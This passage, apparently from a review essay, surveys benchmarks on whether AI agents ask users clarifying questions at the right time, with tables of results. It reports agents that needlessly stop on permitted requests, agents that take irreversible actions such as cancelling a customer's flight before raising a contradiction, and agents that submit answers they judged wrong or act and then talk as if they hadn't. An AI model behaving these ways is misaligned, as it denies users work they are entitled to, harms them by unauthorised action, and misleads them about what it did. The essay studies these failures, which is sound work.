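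Early work also remains useful if later information adds to it instead of contradicting it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks in October 2026, with the requirements given either all at the start or in stages. Later requirements extended the earlier ones and never cancelled them. Average success was 40.3% with all requirements upfront, 51.6% in stages, and 64.1% in stages when the user also reported faults. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, scored 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1% in the same three conditions.

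All 12 models did better when they received the request in stages, so having the full request at the start isn't always the upper limit assumed in the PwC experiment. However, the gain can't be attributed to timing alone, because each stage also gave the agent another working turn, and the simulated user left out requirements that already worked, which helped the agent infer what didn't. The JetBrains pilot, which split task descriptions into three fixed messages, found no consistent change in success.

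Late information can reduce accuracy if the model treats it as unreliable. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections into the reasoning of open-weight models while the models worked on maths and programming problems without tools. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Many of the errors came from models that treated the correction as unreliable and continued with the original problem. When the researchers added a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, saying that the user had verified the correction, the loss in accuracy disappeared on the easier maths problems and shrank on the harder ones.

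The PwC results may understate the value of asking, because the agents received facts they hadn't requested. A model that has just asked a question has less reason to distrust the reply.

### Wasted work

Even if a late answer makes it possible to complete the task, the agent may have spent time and money on work it has to discard. Gulati and colleagues measure this waste as the share of actions before the answer that don't appear in a run with the full request.

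| Answer arrives at | TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro (number of actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 0.7 |
| 30% | 9.6% | 39.7% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 13.7% | 49.2% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 17.6% | 52.6% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 21.7% | 52.9% | 10.4 |

The number of wasted actions grows faster than the percentages, because the number of actions before the answer also grows. In a 20-action task from TheAgentCompany, 13.7% of the first 10 actions is 1.4 wasted actions, while 21.7% of the first 18 is 3.9.

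The measure counts useful exploration as waste. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records has to list the tables, a step it could skip if it knew. Gulati and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit. Two runs with the full request would also differ from each other, and the paper doesn't report by how much. The 38.4% on MCP-Atlas mostly concerns a single first action, and answers about the goal at that point still gave nearly the full score, so the waste can't have affected the outcome much.

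### When the models chose to ask

In a separate set of 300 sessions, three models worked on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany and could question a simulated user at any point. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The median first question came halfway through the run for both models that asked. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.71 questions and Claude asked exactly one.

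The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. Gemini never asked. All three models asked much more often in Pu and colleagues' trials on the same benchmark, so how often a model asks depends heavily on the setup.

Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that Claude may have asked better questions. They are right to leave this as a hypothesis, because Claude asked nothing in 77 of its sessions and the two models differ in many other ways.

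They also conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. But the evidence for asking about goals in the first tenth of a task comes from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used TheAgentCompany. On that benchmark, an answer about the goal scored 0.11 when it came 10% of the way through the task and 0.12 at 90%, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 would have done better by asking sooner.

### The price of a short look

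The 10% results are the most useful for choosing between asking first and acting first. Of the 11 combinations of benchmark and missing fact, seven scored at least as well with an answer at 10% as with the full request, and an eighth scored only 0.02 lower. The other three scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower. On MCP-Atlas, 10% nearly always means one action, so a single look-up before the question would probably lower the score only a little if the goal is missing, and possibly more if an input is missing.

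The experiment didn't test asking a question before any action, and nobody told the agents to start with a harmless look-up. The results suggest how much value an answer loses after a short delay, but not how much the look-up would improve the question.

These figures also depend on when the answer arrives, and a real user may take a while to reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), an October follow-up that cites the PwC study, models an agent that can search, ask, or do work that doesn't need the missing fact. In each period the user is available with probability *a*, so a single question waits 1/*a* periods on average. If *a* is 0.2 and each action takes one period, a question sent after action 2 of a 20-action task gets its answer around action 7. That is past the 30% mark, where an answer about the goal had lost three-quarters of its value on MCP-Atlas.

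In this model, asking sooner can be better when the agent has other work to do, because the user can answer while it works. The agent can also keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, so it has less need to choose between searching and asking. If several agents share one user, though, a question that one agent could have settled by searching may delay another agent's question that only the user can answer. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, a policy that accounted for these delays cut total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules.

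Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows which steps don't depend on the missing fact, so the work it does while waiting for an answer is never wasted. An agent that has misread the goal may not be able to tell which steps those are.

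## Whether agents know when and what to ask

Deciding request by request whether to ask first works better than a fixed rule only if the agent can notice when it lacks information that only the user can supply, and can ask for it precisely enough to get it. If the decision to ask is left to an agent that never suspects the traveller has a deadline, it will book the evening flight without asking. If it asks only "Any other preferences?", the traveller may mention window seats but not the deadline.

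### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know both when and what to ask. It uses 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 questions from BIRD, where an agent answers plain-language questions by writing database queries. Trained annotators put three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one question refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

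The annotators removed each answer from everything the agent could read and rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill by guessing, such as a default of three retries. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model solved it nearly 90% of the time with the answers supplied. The agent sends its questions to a tool, where a second language model checks whether each one targets a listed gap. The tool returns the answer if the question matches and "irrelevant question" otherwise. A question that covers two gaps gets at most one answer, and a very broad question gets none.

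The main comparison keeps the model fixed and varies whether it has the answers from the start or must ask for them. In April 2026, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three attempts with full information, and 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. (The detailed results average to 77% to 87% for the first range, a small discrepancy.)

The all-or-nothing design makes this fall steeper than the models' judgment alone would. An agent has to close every gap to pass, and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If its chances on each gap were independent, it would close all four in

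0.61⁴ ≈ 14%

of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39%. So a model can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Some real users would be satisfied with three out of four.

In another test, Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database questions and the tool for asking, but no access to the database or its documentation. The share of gaps it closed fell from 61% to 11%. It did best on contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself. The annotators designed the gaps to surface during the work, so other tasks may show a smaller drop. An agent that asks first can also ask again later, but one that asked only at the start of these tasks would miss most of what it needed to know.

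### Scoring the questions

Solving a task takes skill as well as good questions, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions separately. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Recall is the share of gaps that its questions close. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent asks ten questions, three of which are useful, and misses one of four gaps. Its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 0.75, so its Ask-F1 is

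2 × 0.3 × 0.75 / 1.05 ≈ 0.43.

An agent that asks one useful question and stops has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for an Ask-F1 of 0.40. An agent that asks 16 questions and closes all four gaps also scores 0.40. Only the second of these could pass the task, yet it ranks below the agent that missed one gap. Ask-F1 measures how efficiently an agent asks, but it is a weak indicator of whether the agent learned enough to do the job. Unlike the gain per question, it penalizes an agent that asks one good question and leaves the other gaps open.

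### Too few questions or the wrong ones

The published averages are enough to calculate how many questions each model wasted on a typical task and how many gaps it left open. The database tasks have 4.0 gaps on average, and the coding tasks have 3.6.

| Model | Database: asked | Wasted | Gaps missed | Coding: asked | Wasted | Gaps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
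| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The two GPT models mainly asked too few questions. About half of their questions addressed a missing detail, but they asked fewer than two per task. Gemini asked many questions on database tasks, and nearly two-thirds of them were unnecessary. Claude also asked many on coding tasks, where only about a quarter were useful. Both models still overlooked more than one missing detail per task, so an agent can ask too many questions without asking all the necessary ones.

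Agents that notice a gap don't always ask about it either. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' failures by cause. By that classification, Claude recognized that it was stuck or that its answer was wrong but submitted the answer anyway in 9 of 20 database failures when it had nobody to ask, and in 8 of 20 when somebody was available. The samples are small, but they suggest that some agents need a push to act on doubts they already have.

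The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, which solved 29% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 27%. Both are several releases older than the models of December 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the coding tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and 27% of the database tasks, up from 17%. Its overall precision stayed at 53% while its recall rose from 25% to 53%, so it asked about roughly twice as many of the gaps without becoming less accurate. Opus 4.7 hardly changed from its predecessor, with a recall of 50% and a precision of 36%.

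That jump undermines one of the paper's conclusions, that training gives each model family a stable and distinctive way of failing. The paper describes GPT models as acting too soon, but a single release took GPT from among the worst at finding gaps to the best.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

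With four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a useless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the average reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. Few users would tolerate questions that are so rarely useful, but a generous reward makes sense for a model that starts out asking too few questions.

After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model had higher precision, recall and task success on 30 new tasks of the same kind. Training on database tasks also improved performance on code tasks, and vice versa, but by less. The rise in precision suggests that the model didn't only learn to ask more, which would probably have wasted more questions. However, 30 tasks is a small test, and the reward depends on a complete list of the gaps, which nobody has for real requests.

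### Longer conversations and better questions

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) examines whether good results are associated with asking more questions or better ones. The benchmark includes 38 professional consultations in which a simulated user starts with an incomplete request and answers questions for up to eight rounds. In one, a borrower wants advice on paying off a mortgage early, and the agent has to find out the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and how many instalments the borrower has paid.

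Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and graded the conversations. It rated how well the questions covered a list of facts fixed in advance and how logically one question led to the next. The score for question quality is the average of the two ratings.

Across 13 models, the share of tasks a model passed in all three attempts correlated strongly with the quality of its questioning (r = 0.87) but barely with its average number of rounds (r = 0.07). These correlations compare different models, so they can't show what would happen if one model asked better questions.

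The first figure is also weak evidence because most models averaged between three and five rounds, which leaves little variation in conversation length. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.58, so the data don't rule out a strong effect of conversation length in either direction.

The second may partly reflect general ability. A model that understands mortgages knows which figures matter and also what to do with them, so it would earn high marks for its questions and its advice even if the questions added nothing. The benchmark's other results support this suspicion. Its workflow tasks have no simulated user, yet across the same models, success on those tasks correlates with success in the consultations at about 0.66. Without MiMo V2 Omni, which did unusually badly in the consultations, the correlation is about 0.85. (This assumes that the model left out of the 13 was Nemotron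 3 Super, the only one below the range of scores reported for them.)

Part of the correlation also comes from the grading. In a sample consultation about statistics, questioning accounts for 35% of the completion score. The conversation scored 0.82, above the passing threshold of 0.75, but the same final advice would have failed if the judge had given both ratings of its questions less than about 0.49. Across 1,421 individual conversations, the correlation between questioning and success was weaker, at 0.53.

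One of the workflow tasks gives clearer evidence of agents asking too little. An email tells the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang in different departments. Nine of 14 models scored zero on all three attempts because they sent the message without asking which Zhang was meant. Looking up the name was enough to reveal the ambiguity, and one short question would have resolved it.

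### Needless stopping and needless acting

Every HiL-Bench task and every consultation contains a gap the model should ask about, so a model that always asks never gets a request it should simply have carried out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) pairs each request that should make an agent stop with a nearly identical one that shouldn't. In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass email "for booking STN-48291" and save its attachment. The other version leaves out the booking code, and the inbox holds several boarding passes.

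There are 263 pairs, and the agent gets a pair right only if it completes one version and stops on the other. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. Stopping can mean asking or refusing, and some pairs involve broken tools or dangerous instructions, so the test covers more than clarifying questions. The table shows six of the 17 models.

| Model | Completed when it should | Stopped when it should | Both right |
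|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |

Sixteen of the 17 models did better at completing tasks than at stopping when they should. The exception was Opus 4.7, which stopped needlessly on 19% of the requests it should have carried out, compared with 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro ties with Opus 4.7 overall but is weaker at stopping than at completing tasks, so the two would frustrate different users.

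On the requests that called for stopping, agents went ahead in about 22% of runs. In another 18%, they held back from the critical action but neither refused nor asked. This avoids a wrong booking, but the traveller doesn't know she needs to reply. In the worst cases, just under 3% of runs, the agent acted and then talked as if it hadn't. In a flight task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled the customer's flight before pointing out the contradiction.

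The agents had more trouble with ambiguous actions than with missing details. On average, the 17 models got both versions right in 51% of pairs with a missing detail and 39% of pairs with an ambiguous action, such as "finalizing" an email draft, which could mean saving or sending it. Pu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced details with vague phrases.

When the problem appeared only in a tool's output, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly saw the problem and continued anyway. That conclusion may be too strong, because an agent can retrieve text containing a warning without the warning affecting its reasoning.

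A model's balance between acting and stopping, including how often it over-asks, also depends on the software around it. When the researchers ran Opus 4.7 in a different agent program, it stopped correctly 92% of the time, up from 79%, but completed only 70% of the tasks it should have, down from 76%.

### Asking and searching from the same point

Unlike those benchmarks, *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, October 2026) has the same agent try both asking and acting. Using ToolSandbox, the researchers saved runs at 1,036 decision points and restarted from each point once for every available type of action: a question to the user, a search, a reversible change or an irreversible one. After that one forced turn, the agent chose its own actions. The agents were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both small models.

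The researchers scored each restart on success, then subtracted points for interaction and for unauthorized irreversible actions. They compared various ways of choosing the action with the single action type that did best on each test set.

| Choice at every decision point | Score relative to the best single type |
|---|---|
| Search | −0.007 |
| Reversible change | −0.039 |
| Question to the user | −0.165 |
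| Irreversible change | −0.210 |
| Trained controller | +0.009 |
| Best action in hindsight | +0.111 |

This is a rare comparison of asking and searching with the model and situation held constant, and searching did much better. But many of the decision points came partway through a run, when the user may already have supplied everything needed, and the interaction penalty lowers the score of every question. The result is good evidence against asking at every step, but weaker evidence on whether to ask a single opening question when the user has left something out.

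The last row supports asking selectively, because an agent that always knew which action would turn out best would gain 0.111 over any fixed choice. Luck inflates that figure, since the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the runs. Even so, their controller, a small model trained on these outcomes to pick the action, captured only 8% of the possible gain and gained nothing on new families of tasks.

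The controller chose to ask at 0.36% of decision points. To find out why, Liu, Jiao and colleagues built 24 pairs of situations with the same missing fact. In the first situation of each pair, the fact was in the environment, so the right choice was to search. In the second, only the user knew it, so the right choice was to ask. The controller preferred searching in both situations in all 24 pairs. It had learned that searching usually works, but not to distinguish between facts in the environment and facts only the user knew. An adaptation of SAGE-Agent's rule made the opposite error. It intervened at every step, mostly with questions, and scored 0.15 lower than the controller over complete runs.

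### What a blanket instruction would do

In these tests, agents most often fail by proceeding without asking a necessary question. The second most common failure is asking a question that misses the point, and only some models have a serious problem with stopping needlessly. Instructing the models to ask more should therefore help most of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by rerunning three models with one of two additions to their instructions. Under the mild addition, the agent may ask or decline if an important detail is unclear. Under the strong one, it must not proceed unless the request is unambiguous, consistent and achievable.

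| Model | Pairs right: no addition | Mild | Strong | Needless stops: no addition | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 29.1% | 40.7% |

Both additions helped the two models that rarely stopped and hurt the one that already stopped often. With the strong version, Opus held back needlessly on two requests in five. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers wrote the strong version knowing what kinds of problem the benchmark contains, and the Gemini reruns used a different provider from the original run.

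Half the requests in the benchmark call for stopping, which is surely more than in ordinary use. If a wrong action and a needless stop are equally bad, the strong instruction improves Gemini 3 Flash's results only when more than about 18% of requests call for stopping, and Opus 4.7's only when more than 59% do. DeepSeek improved on both kinds of request, so it would benefit whatever that share is. The thresholds would be much lower for non-refundable bookings, where a wrong action is worse than a needless stop.

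Neither instruction required the agent to ask a question before its first tool call. Such a rule would be a poor fix for a model with bad judgment, because it would force the agent to ask when it knows least. Opus 4.6 could identify only 11% of the database gaps from the request alone, so for those tasks it would work better to tell the agent to look first and then ask about whatever is still unclear.

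More questions would also help some models much more than others. GPT-5.3 Codex asked one question per database task, and about 55% of those questions were useful. If it asked four questions and the same share were useful, it would close about 2.2 of the four gaps instead of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 already asked nearly five questions per coding task, but only 26% were useful. At that rate it would need 13 or 14 questions to close every gap, and most users would stop answering long before then.
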